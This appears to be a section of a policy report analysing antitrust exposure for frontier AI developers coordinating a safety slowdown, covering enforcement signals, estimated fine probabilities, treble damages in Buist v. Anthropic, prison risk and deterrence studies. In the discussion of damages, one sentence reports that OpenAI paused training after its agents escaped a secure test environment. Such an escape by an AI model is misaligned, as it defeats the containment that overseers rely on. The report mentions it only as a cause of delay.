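### How the design changes the risk

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one company's model fails a safety test, other companies pause work on similar models. The scheme has four versions, which Felstead assesses mainly by what the companies promise each other.

| Version | What each developer promises | Evidence of an agreement | Felstead's assessment |
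|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing | Similar conduct under public pressure | Little concern |
| Mutual auditor | In a separate contract with a shared auditor, to pause when its own or a rival's model fails | The matching contracts and the auditor's notices | Risky but defensible |
| Pausing agreement | In a joint contract, to commission tests, notify the others and pause | The contract itself | Considerable risk of per se treatment |
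| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | None needed to explain the pause | No violation |

The auditor version is easier to defend if the auditor is independent and applies tests that leave no room for discretion. The companies could then argue that they had no say in when a pause began, and so could not use it to protect a product launch.

Verification carries a second risk because a company checking that a rival has really stopped may need to know what the rival is training, how many chips it is using and when it plans to release the model. Felstead warned that exchanging projected release dates or pricing plans could weaken competition even without a formal agreement, and that access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer this information. An auditor that saw everything but told the other companies only whether a model had passed would avoid most of this problem.

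OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But assisting a rival would need the rival's consent, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thought the arrangement might then become an unlawful agreement to restrict output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that the arrangement may never come about.

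### The view that safety cooperation is mostly lawful

Many lawyers think the danger of antitrust liability for most safety work is exaggerated. Felstead's longer paper concluded that developers would be unlikely to raise serious concerns by testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly building models for safety research, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

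In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts specifically about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most respondents opposed an antitrust exemption, and several thought existing law was adequate. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns within the present rules. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

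One panellist objected that weighing lost competition against safety would be beyond the antitrust agencies' expertise, and that the Professional Engineers decision arguably rules it out. This objection seems right for a slowdown. A shared test can improve the companies' products, which counts as a benefit under the rule of reason. But when companies agree to release those products later, the benefit they claim comes from competing less. The optimistic view is therefore convincing for testing and sharing information, but much less so for agreements to slow down.

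### What American enforcers have signalled

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded to Amodei's September essay within three days. He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" if companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, and he said President Trump would set the government's AI policy (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026).

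By October, the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But refusing to exempt an agreement does not mean prosecuting it. An official who thinks the developers want to exclude competitors might sue them, or might leave them with the legal risk they already have.

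In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council advised antitrust enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing that at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking each other. A slowdown agreement would end that competition, so his advice is poor evidence that the White House would tolerate one.

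The Justice Department's position matters most for fines. In April the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). He spoke after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models. The administration has promised to help companies coordinate against such copying, so it does not object to all cooperation between AI rivals.

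Assefi replaced Abigail Slater, who resigned in February at the White House's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster* (2026). The department had dismissed two of her deputies the previous summer. Bloomberg Government's *‘Good Riddance’* reported that her superiors had often taken important decisions away from her and that companies hired lobbyists close to Trump to get around her.

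These changes make federal enforcement harder to predict. A developer on good terms with the White House might expect to avoid a case, and one on bad terms might fear a case that career lawyers would not have brought. American cartel fines had also fallen to almost nothing in 2025. But prosecutors generally have five years from the end of a conspiracy to bring charges. If the developers slowed down until the end of 2027, prosecutors could charge them until the end of 2032, nearly four years into the next presidential term.

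### States that can act alone

State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's law, without the Justice Department's approval. The department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation in early 2026, but a group of states continued the case, and in April a federal jury found that Live Nation had broken the law.

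Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Enforcement to Survive Through States, Private Parties* expected states and private plaintiffs to keep enforcing antitrust law while the Justice Department retreats. They may find it harder without federal help, though. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Chief’s Exit Shakes Up Private Litigants, States*, lawyers pointed out that private plaintiffs often ask the department to support their arguments in court and that states work closely with its staff.

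A slowdown agreement would be unusually easy for both groups to challenge because its terms would be partly public. The Buist subscribers have already sued. But such cases lead mainly to damages and court orders. They raise the chance of a fine only a little, because some states can seek civil penalties.

### The European Commission

The European Commission can fine companies without a criminal trial, and EU law covers agreements made abroad if the companies carry them out in Europe. The Commission fined Google in July while the United States was threatening tariffs, which suggests that US opposition alone would not stop it from imposing fines.

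An agreement can fall under Article 101 even if the parties have good intentions. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice considered a plan by Irish beef processors to cut their industry's capacity by about a quarter, after a study found too many plants. The processors that stayed in business would pay others to leave. The court held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, even if the processors wanted to rescue a struggling industry, and that they could defend it only under the exemption in Article 101(3). Developers that agreed to build fewer data centres would be in much the same position.

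European courts accept some restrictions that serve a legitimate public aim, such as professional rules for lawyers. In its 2023 European Superleague judgment, the Court of Justice held that agreements with the object of restricting competition cannot be justified this way. A slowdown agreement would probably have that object, so a violation is easier to establish in Europe than in the United States.

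Whether the Commission would bring the case is less certain. It chooses which complaints to pursue, and the EU has its own law on the risks of advanced AI. Officials who want safer models might be reluctant to punish companies for taking longer to develop them. But they might also object to a few American companies deciding the pace of a technology that European businesses depend on.

### A rough estimate

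Suppose that four developers sign a formal agreement and carry it out. The Justice Department has a 5% chance of bringing criminal charges and would win half the time, so the chance of an American fine is 2.5%. The European Commission has a 30% chance of pursuing the case, and its fine would survive appeal 80% of the time, so the chance of a European fine is 24%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one fine is

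1 − (0.975 × 0.76) = 26%.

These inputs are guesses, and reasonable people could halve or double any of them. They reflect how each fine would come about. An American fine needs prosecutors willing to treat a novel, public safety agreement as a crime, while the European Commission need only apply its ordinary procedure to an agreement that closely matches the treaty's wording. Unless the American figure is far too low, most of the risk of a fine comes from Europe.

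In the earlier example, where a developer wanted to slow down mainly for public safety, a $5 billion fine would deter it from joining the agreement if the chance of punishment was above 20%. At 26%, it would stay out. If the chance of the Commission pursuing the case were 20% instead of 30%, the total chance of punishment would fall to 18%, and the developer would join. A modest change in how likely its lawyers thought the Commission was to act could therefore reverse the decision.

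The design of the agreement could also change the chance of a fine. If the developers promised each other nothing and only matched each other's delays, there might be a 5% chance that the Commission would pursue them and a 40% chance that it would succeed if it did. The chance of a European fine would then be 2%, and the chance of an American one would be close to zero. But the developers would be much less sure that their rivals would keep to the slower pace.

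### What could lower the risk beforehand

If companies describe a plan in detail, the Justice Department can tell them in advance, in a "business review letter", whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department keeps the right to sue later, but according to its regulation on these letters, it has never brought criminal charges over a plan it had cleared after full disclosure. A favourable letter would therefore remove nearly all of the 2.5% risk in the example. It would not bind the states or private plaintiffs, and it would barely change the 24% European risk unless the American government's approval made the Commission more hesitant.

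Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, recommended this procedure for Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to an unreleased model so they could find and repair security flaws. Singh pointed out that the department issued such letters quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to work together. But those suppliers were trying to deliver more goods sooner, and an application to deliver less would be much harder to approve, especially for officials who had already called the idea moat-digging. If the department refused and the developers went ahead anyway, prosecutors could more easily show that they had known the risk.

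General guidelines would help companies that cannot wait for a letter. The Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for views on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, was among those that asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies had issued none by August.

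Reviving the old guidelines would do little for frontier developers. Their "safety zones" covered collaborators with a combined market share of no more than 20%, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. The leading developers' combined share would exceed 20%, and a slowdown that included all of them would leave fewer than three such rivals. The agencies could instead issue new guidelines promising to apply the rule of reason to pauses triggered by a failed test. That would make criminal charges very unlikely, though a later administration could withdraw the promise.

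The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Ventures that notify the government also face single rather than treble damages. Joint safety testing could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their own products, as a coordinated delay does. Felstead proposed amending the act to cover pauses that are limited in time, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

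Congress could also exempt slowdown agreements from antitrust law. In June, Bob Latta, a Republican congressman, drafted an exemption for companies that delay or limit the training or release of AI to reduce listed security risks, including AI that improves itself in a dangerous way. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the companies to first send written notice to the Attorney General and the FTC. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce those risks.

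The word "exclusively" could make it harder for developers that also expected to save billions of dollars to qualify for the exemption. Latta defined the word by how the companies use the information and help they exchange, so the savings alone might not defeat the exemption, but internal emails showing that the companies welcomed a rest from price competition might. The draft also denies immunity if the Attorney General or the FTC determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Read literally, this would make much of the protection depend on the officials whom the developers want protection from.

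On 23 July, a bipartisan group that included Latta introduced a similar bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, in both chambers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors had developed an earlier version of the proposal, explained that the bill covers coordinated delays if the companies notify the Justice Department first. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger, even if the companies had acted in good faith. A company that met the conditions would therefore risk a court order to end the delay, but not a fine.

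The bill has broad support, but its supporters may not favour a slowdown. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage and did not mention delays. Google's endorsement in the same announcement was about sharing information on threats and developing common standards.

Congress had not settled by the autumn whether to grant an AI antitrust exemption. The House bill that PolicySoup lists as *H.R. 9914* (2026) went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). In mid-November, the Chamber of Commerce's panel was still debating whether there should be any exemption.

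Supporters of an exemption argue that guidance cannot protect companies from private lawsuits. They point to 2014, when the antitrust agencies declared that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally lawful, but companies remained so unsure that Congress passed an exemption the following year. Most of the Chamber's panellists preferred guidance to an exemption, and one pointed out that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw than a statute. Another wanted direct regulation of AI instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to guard against its risks. For an agreement to slow down, the supporters of an exemption have the stronger legal argument, because guidance from two agencies cannot overrule the Supreme Court's decision in Professional Engineers.

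The developers can safely campaign together for a new law. The Supreme Court held in Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight (1961) that competitors do not break the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government, even if the law they want would harm their rivals. That protection covers only the campaign, so developers who agreed to pause while waiting for Congress to act could still be prosecuted for the pause.

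## Damages, prison and court orders

A developer that avoids a fine for joining a slowdown agreement could still owe heavy damages, because American customers can sue the members of a cartel without waiting for antitrust authorities to act. A court can also order the companies to stop, however rich they are, and executives risk prison under the Sherman Act.

### How damages work in the United States

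The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone who loses money or property through an antitrust violation recover three times the loss ("treble damages"). Under Landes's rule, which sets the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment, trebling is about right if violators pay in one case out of three. That justification is weaker for a public slowdown agreement, since nobody has to detect it, but courts would still treble the damages.

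Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum, including the losses of its rivals' customers. In Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute. Suppose four developers cost their customers $1 billion, which a court trebles to $3 billion. If three of them settle early for $200 million each, the court subtracts $600 million from the trebled amount, and the fourth owes the remaining $2.4 billion, even if its own customers lost only $50 million. Each defendant therefore has a strong reason to settle before the others, even if it expects to win.

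A losing defendant also pays the plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees, but plaintiffs who lose do not pay the defendant's. Lawyers for a class (a large group of people with the same complaint) usually work for a share of the money they recover, so subscribers who have each lost a few dollars can sue at almost no cost.

Companies can sometimes limit their liability to the actual loss. A cartel member that reports the cartel to the Justice Department and helps the plaintiffs owes only the loss from its own sales, but members of a public agreement would have little to report. Liability for joint research can also be limited to the actual loss, though a coordinated delay probably would not qualify.

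State attorneys general can recover treble damages on behalf of consumers in their states. In the European Union, customers recover only their actual loss plus interest, and defendants can claim contributions from each other. European claims become much easier after the Commission has issued a decision, because national courts must then accept that the infringement happened.

### The largest settlements

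Private cases have cost some companies more than any competition fine. The table compares the largest American antitrust settlements with the record fines, converted to dollars.

| Payment | Type | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and banks, card fees paid by shops | Settlement, 2019 | $5.6 billion |
| Google, Android | EU fine, 2018 | $4.7 billion |
| Truck makers, all companies | EU fines, 2016–17 | $4.3 billion |
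| Visa and Mastercard, debit cards | Settlement, 2003 | $3.05 billion |
| NCAA and its conferences, athletes' pay | Settlement, 2025 | $2.8 billion |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, payments to hospitals and doctors | Settlement, 2025 | $2.8 billion |
| Banks, currency trading | Settlements, 2018 | $2.3 billion |
| Citicorp, currency trading | US fine, 2015 | $0.9 billion |

Several defendants shared each of these settlements, so the totals are better compared with the truck makers' combined fines than with Google's. The same conduct can lead to both a fine and payments to customers. In the currency case, Citicorp paid its $925 million fine, and its parent company then paid customers another $402 million.

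Plaintiffs rarely recover three times what they lost, because most cases settle. *Not Treble Damages* (Connor and Lande, 2015) examined 71 cartel cases and found that victims got back their full loss in only 14 of them. The median settlement was 37% of the actual loss.

Anthropic has paid a private settlement larger than the record American competition fine, though in a copyright case. Authors accused it of training Claude on pirated books, and a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, including about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported that the claim had covered as many as 7 million books and that losing at trial could have bankrupted the company.

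American law lets copyright owners claim a fixed minimum, usually $750 per work, without proving that they lost anything. For 7 million books, that minimum would have been $5.25 billion. Antitrust law sets no such minimum, so chatbot subscribers would have to prove their loss before they could claim damages.

### Buist v. Anthropic

In Buist v. Anthropic, filed on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, four chatbot subscribers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

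The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which made the subscriptions worth less. They want treble damages, an injunction (a court order to stop the conduct) and a jury trial.

The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Stan found that it describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver, and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one, show that the companies knew the antitrust risk and deliberately went ahead.

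*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents ChatGPT's analysis of the complaint, though ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, one of the defendants. According to this analysis, the plaintiffs allege that a working group of competitors had operated since July, and they cite OpenAI's questions to members of Congress about whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. The analysis found SpaceXAI less closely connected to the private talks than the other three defendants. SpaceXAI would still be liable for the full damages if a jury decided that it had joined the agreement.

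The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. That is sensible, because the companies' sincerity is largely irrelevant under the Professional Engineers decision. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption.

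The companies did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked them the day after the filing. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December. The companies will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case. They could argue that their leaders endorsed an idea without agreeing on a speed, a date or a limit. In September, Amodei and Altman committed their companies only to giving evaluators access. The companies could also argue that the law protects public appeals to the government.

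The plaintiffs can point to an explicit proposal, same-day replies and confirmed private talks. This is more than the bare parallel conduct that the Supreme Court found insufficient in Twombly, and it may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. But talks about testing models or reporting accidents would not prove an agreement to slow down.

Eleven ChatGPT subscribers have already brought an antitrust class action in the same court. In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), they sued Microsoft over a contract that had required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to private arbitration. The dismissal suggests that the Buist plaintiffs could lose too, but Microsoft was OpenAI's supplier, and courts are more suspicious of agreements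 between direct rivals.

Arbitration could still remove some plaintiffs from the Buist case. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have required American users to arbitrate most disputes individually. The benefit to OpenAI would be limited, because ChatGPT subscribers could try to recover their whole loss from the other three companies.

### What subscribers may have lost

Hardly any models could have been delayed in the six days between Amodei's essay and the lawsuit, so damages were close to zero when the suit was filed. They could grow during the case only if the companies actually slowed down.

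American courts require stricter proof that a plaintiff suffered a loss than of how large the loss was. In Bigelow v. RKO Radio Pictures (1946), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to make a reasonable estimate of damages, because a wrongdoer should not benefit from uncertainty it has caused. The main difficulty for plaintiffs challenging an AI slowdown is therefore to show that they would have had better models sooner without the agreement.

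They could compare the time between releases before and after September, or the four companies with developers outside the agreement. Both comparisons would be messy because developers also delay models for failed training runs, chip shortages and safety problems of their own. Later in September, OpenAI paused training for the second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline. Subscribers can't recover damages for a delay that OpenAI would have chosen anyway.

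The plaintiffs would then have to estimate how much the delay cost them. The monthly fee would probably be the same with or without the delay, so they could not simply measure an overcharge, as buyers from a price-fixing cartel do. Their economists might survey subscribers on how much more they would pay for a better model, or use the price difference between basic and premium plans. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may have lost nothing, but that would not necessarily prevent a class action. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers California let buyers of canned tuna sue as a class, although the sellers argued that 28% of them had not been overcharged.

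Such an estimate can go badly wrong. In 2024 a jury awarded about $4.7 billion to subscribers of Sunday Ticket, a television package of National Football League games. Trebling would have brought the total to about $14 billion. The judge threw out the verdict a few weeks later, partly because the jury had not based its figure on the evidence.

Subscribers can prove a loss more easily if a company has promised them something specific. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, filed in the Northern District of California, Claude subscribers allege that Anthropic exaggerated how much use its most expensive plans offered. On 6 November a magistrate judge dismissed part of the case but let the rest proceed, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). These subscribers can compare the use Anthropic advertised with the use they got, while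 the Buist plaintiffs have to compare the models they got with models that may never have existed.

### An illustrative claim

If *R* is the annual subscription revenue, *v* the share of the subscription's value that customers lost, and *T* the duration in years, the trebled damages are

*D* = 3 × *R* × *v* × *T*.

Suppose American subscribers pay the four companies a total of $30 billion a year and the slowdown lasts one year. The $30 billion figure is invented, because published totals, such as the about $17 billion Anthropic reported for the third quarter, include revenue from business customers and other countries.

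| Assumed loss of value | Loss on a $20 monthly plan | Actual loss | Trebled damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 10 cents | $0.15 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 1% | 20 cents | $0.3 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5% | $1 | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 10% | $2 | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| 20% | $4 | $6 billion | $18 billion |

The damages depend almost entirely on the assumed loss. At 1%, they are about the same as the record American fine, and at 5%, they are close to the Android fine. No one knows which row is realistic. The plaintiffs' economist could probably defend 10%, and the companies' economist could defend zero.

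The percentage loss may also not be constant, because the gap between the slowed models and the ones customers would have had should widen over time. If the loss grows from zero by 10 percentage points a year, it averages 5% over one year, and the trebled damages are $4.5 billion. Over two years it averages 10%, and the damages are $18 billion, four times as much, so a short pause would carry much less risk than a long slowdown.

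Business customers could claim more than chatbot subscribers because they spend more. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year. If all its customers lost 1% of that over one year, damages would be about $2 billion after trebling, though the real figure would be lower because foreign customers often cannot use American antitrust law. The Buist case covers only paying subscribers, but a large company that uses Claude throughout its business might well bring its own.

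Damages add to the fine a company expects. The developer in the earlier example would gain $1 billion from a slowdown for public safety. With an 18% chance of a $5 billion fine, its expected fine is $0.9 billion, so it joins. If it also faces a 15% chance of $4.5 billion in damages and would pay a quarter of them, its expected cost rises by about $170 million, to just over $1 billion, and it stays out. The expected cost is higher still if the other companies settle for small amounts and leave it to pay most of the damages. Damages alone would not have deterred this company.

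### Prison sentences

The Sherman Act makes it a felony for individuals as well as companies to take part in an illegal agreement. A company may be able to pay a convicted executive's fine, but the executive must serve any prison sentence personally. In 2004, Congress raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to ten and the maximum fine for an individual to $1 million.

In the 2010s, the Justice Department usually charged a few dozen people a year in cartel cases. Almost all had fixed prices, rigged bids or divided up customers, mostly in secret. Prison sentences typically ran from several months to two years. Two executives of AU Optronics, the display-panel maker, received three years each in 2012. The longest sentence for an antitrust offence alone is five years, given in 2013 to the president of a shipping company for fixing the price of freight to Puerto Rico.

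An AI executive could in theory face a longer prison term. The federal sentencing guideline recommends more time when the agreement affects more sales. It suggests about six and a half to eight years for a first offender if those sales exceed $1.85 billion, before any increase for leading the group. The four developers sell much more than that in a year. But the guideline is advisory, and a judge would probably give a much shorter sentence to someone who had acted openly and with a public purpose.

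Prosecutors would also have to convince a jury. In 2016 the Justice Department warned that it would start treating companies' agreements not to hire each other's employees as crimes. It later charged DaVita, which runs dialysis clinics, and its former chief executive over such agreements. The judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that the defendants intended to divide up the market for employees, and in 2022 the jury acquitted both. AI executives could call witnesses to show that they wanted to prevent a disaster, and jurors might sympathise even if the judge told them that good motives were no defence.

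The DaVita case also suggests that executives would get some warning before the department extended criminal law to slowdown agreements. But they would still face some risk of prosecution. The chief executives have discussed the antitrust problem in public, so they could hardly claim later that they had not thought of it. Prosecutors would also find a slowdown agreement much easier to charge if the companies secretly agreed on prices or release dates as well. Anyone who deleted messages about the agreement in order to obstruct an investigation could face up to twenty years in prison, even if the agreement was legal.

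With the 2.5% chance of a criminal conviction used earlier and a sentence of a year and a half, the expected time in prison is about two weeks, but few people would weigh the risk that way. An executive willing to risk a few billion dollars of shareholders' money may refuse even a small chance of prison, though one who believes that AI could kill everyone might accept it.

British law is more lenient towards open agreements. People who take part in a cartel in Britain can go to prison for up to five years, but they commit no offence if they publish the relevant details of the agreement in the prescribed way before carrying it out. They also have a defence if they did not intend to hide the agreement from customers or from the competition authority. Google DeepMind's leaders in London could therefore protect themselves from British prosecution by being open about an agreement, although the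 company could still face a fine. The European Commission cannot imprison anyone, but some EU countries have their own criminal penalties.

### Orders to stop

An injunction could force a company to leave the agreement even if it could afford any fine or damages. Both the government and private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction, and private plaintiffs need to show only that the agreement threatens them with a loss. The Buist subscribers' demand for an injunction is therefore in some ways more dangerous to a slowdown than their demand for money.

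A six-month pause could be over long before a trial, but plaintiffs can ask for a preliminary injunction, which takes effect while the case is still going on. The judge considers whether the plaintiffs will probably win, whether waiting would cause them harm that money cannot repair, how an order would affect each side, and whether it would serve the public interest. The companies could raise the danger of AI as a matter of public interest, even though safety is a weak defence at trial. They could also point out that money can easily compensate a subscriber for a few dollars of lost value. A preliminary injunction against a genuine safety pause therefore seems unlikely.

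A final injunction could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace, but a judge would not order them to train larger models, so each could go on slowing down alone. The agreement would no longer be useful, however, because no company could rely on its rivals' promises.

A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court and fined daily. In April 2025 a judge in the Northern District of California found that Apple had deliberately disobeyed an order about its App Store and asked prosecutors to consider criminal charges against the company and one of its executives.

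The European Commission can also order companies to end an infringement, and can fine those that refuse up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Alphabet's 2025 sales, that would be up to about $55 million a day, which would exceed the Android fine in less than three months. A rich company could still pay for a while, but it would owe more each day until it ended the slowdown, which it could do at once.

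The developers would also have trouble enforcing an illegal agreement against each other. Article 101 makes prohibited agreements void, and American courts generally refuse to enforce promises that illegally restrict competition. If one company signed a contract to pause and then released a new model, the others might have no legal remedy. Anthropic wanted a pause that participants could verify, but detecting a violation is less useful if nobody can enforce the agreement.

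### Documents, executives' time and disclosure

A company starts paying to defend a case well before any judgment. Felstead thought its lawyers would have to ask whether it wanted to face years of litigation, with the possibility of treble damages, further class actions and suits by state attorneys general. That could discourage even cooperation that the courts would eventually have allowed.

In American lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a process called discovery. Hetzscholdt lists the evidence that could decide the Buist case: meeting agendas, internal messages, board papers, technical plans, and communications about release schedules and computing. Finding and reviewing these documents can cost a company tens of millions of dollars. That is a small sum for any of the defendants, but what the documents contain could do them more damage. An email in which an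 employee welcomed a rest from price competition would help the plaintiffs far more than anything in Amodei's essay. Judges can limit access to trade secrets, but documents used at trial often become public.

AI companies also hold unusual kinds of records. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Plaintiffs in a slowdown case might ask for executives' own chatbot conversations, if the executives used chatbots to help plan the agreement.

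Chief executives can often avoid testifying by showing that less senior employees know the same facts. That would be difficult here, because Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis made the key statements themselves. Each might spend days preparing and testifying. They would also have to be careful about what they wrote or said during the case, which could stop them from discussing even the lawful parts of a safety plan.

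Anthropic had to describe such risks to investors when it prepared to sell shares. Its October filing included more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The filing warned that the company's position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). An antitrust case would be one such response. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from later shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects any of these responses.

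Mowshowitz interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic would give evaluators access on its own but would carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry took part. This condition reassures investors that Anthropic will not fall behind by slowing down alone. A plaintiff could also quote the filing as evidence that Anthropic's slowdown depended on its competitors.

A publicly traded company would also have little chance of keeping a slowdown agreement secret. An American public company normally has four business days to announce a major contract outside its ordinary business, and a binding promise to delay its most important product would almost certainly qualify. If Anthropic hid the agreement and its share price fell when the news came out, both shareholders and subscribers could sue. If it announced the agreement, plaintiffs would cite the announcement in the next antitrust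 complaint.

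## How companies have responded to fines and antitrust threats

Economists have mostly studied deterrence in price-fixing cartels, whose members break the law to make money. AI developers that slowed down for safety might make little or no money from it. A closer comparison is with companies that cooperated for a public purpose and then faced an antitrust threat, but there are few such cases and researchers have studied them much less.

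### Bread prices and the threat of a lawsuit

Block, Nold and Sidak (1981), in *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement*, tested whether prosecutions changed the price of white bread. They assumed that charging more makes a cartel more likely to attract attention. A cautious cartel would then choose a price between the competitive price and the most profitable one, and would lower it if enforcement became stricter.

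"The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement" (1981) compared bread prices with the cost of ingredients in American cities between 1965 and 1976, when the Justice Department repeatedly prosecuted bakers. After the department prosecuted bakers in one city, bakers' margins fell there and in neighbouring cities where it had charged nobody. Margins also fell when the department had more money for enforcement.

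Block and colleagues found that antitrust enforcement had lowered the price of bread. Fines can hardly explain this, because until 1974 the Sherman Act limited a company's fine to $50,000. Block and colleagues credited the treble damages that customers could claim in class actions after a prosecution. Newmark re-examined the evidence in *Is Antitrust Enforcement Effective?* (1988) and doubted that enforcement had lowered the price.

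If Block and colleagues were right, companies may respond to legal risk by breaking the law more cautiously. AI developers might agree to pause for three months instead of a year, or reach a looser understanding instead of signing a contract. The threat of punishment would then weaken a slowdown agreement without preventing it.

### What companies told the British authorities

The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to survey about 200 companies and more than 200 competition lawyers for *The Deterrent Effect of Competition Enforcement by the OFT* (2007). Deloitte asked how often companies had dropped or changed a plan because it might break competition law. The lawyers' answers implied that companies abandoned or modified about five cartels for each one the authority acted against, while the companies' answers implied 16. A second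 survey, published in 2011, put the figure for large companies at 28.

These estimates are rough, ranging from five to 28. Respondents had to remember plans that never went ahead, and managers have little reason to admit in a government survey that their company ignores the law. The surveys suggest that legal advice stops some agreements, but they are less reliable as evidence of how many.

Deloitte also asked which penalties mattered most. The companies ranked criminal punishment first, followed by the disqualification of directors and bad publicity. Fines came fourth, ahead only of private damages claims. Managers apparently feared criminal punishment even though no British court had yet sent anyone to prison for the cartel offence.

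The low ranking of damages contrasts with the American bread study, probably because private claims were still rare in Britain. Even so, the survey suggests that people who compare AI budgets with fines are focusing on a penalty that managers consider less important than several others.

### How investors react

*The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta, 2013) measured how far a company's shares fell when investors learned of a case against it. It compared the shares' actual movement with the movement expected from the rest of the market, and attributed the difference to the news. On average, a surprise inspection by the European Commission reduced a company's value by about 2.9%, and a decision against the company reduced it by about 3.6%.

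The fine explained at most about 9% of the total loss. The researchers argued that most of the rest was profit the company would lose by having to stop the illegal conduct. They inferred this by elimination, since investors' reasons for selling cannot be determined from share prices. Some of the loss could instead reflect legal fees, private claims or distrust of management.

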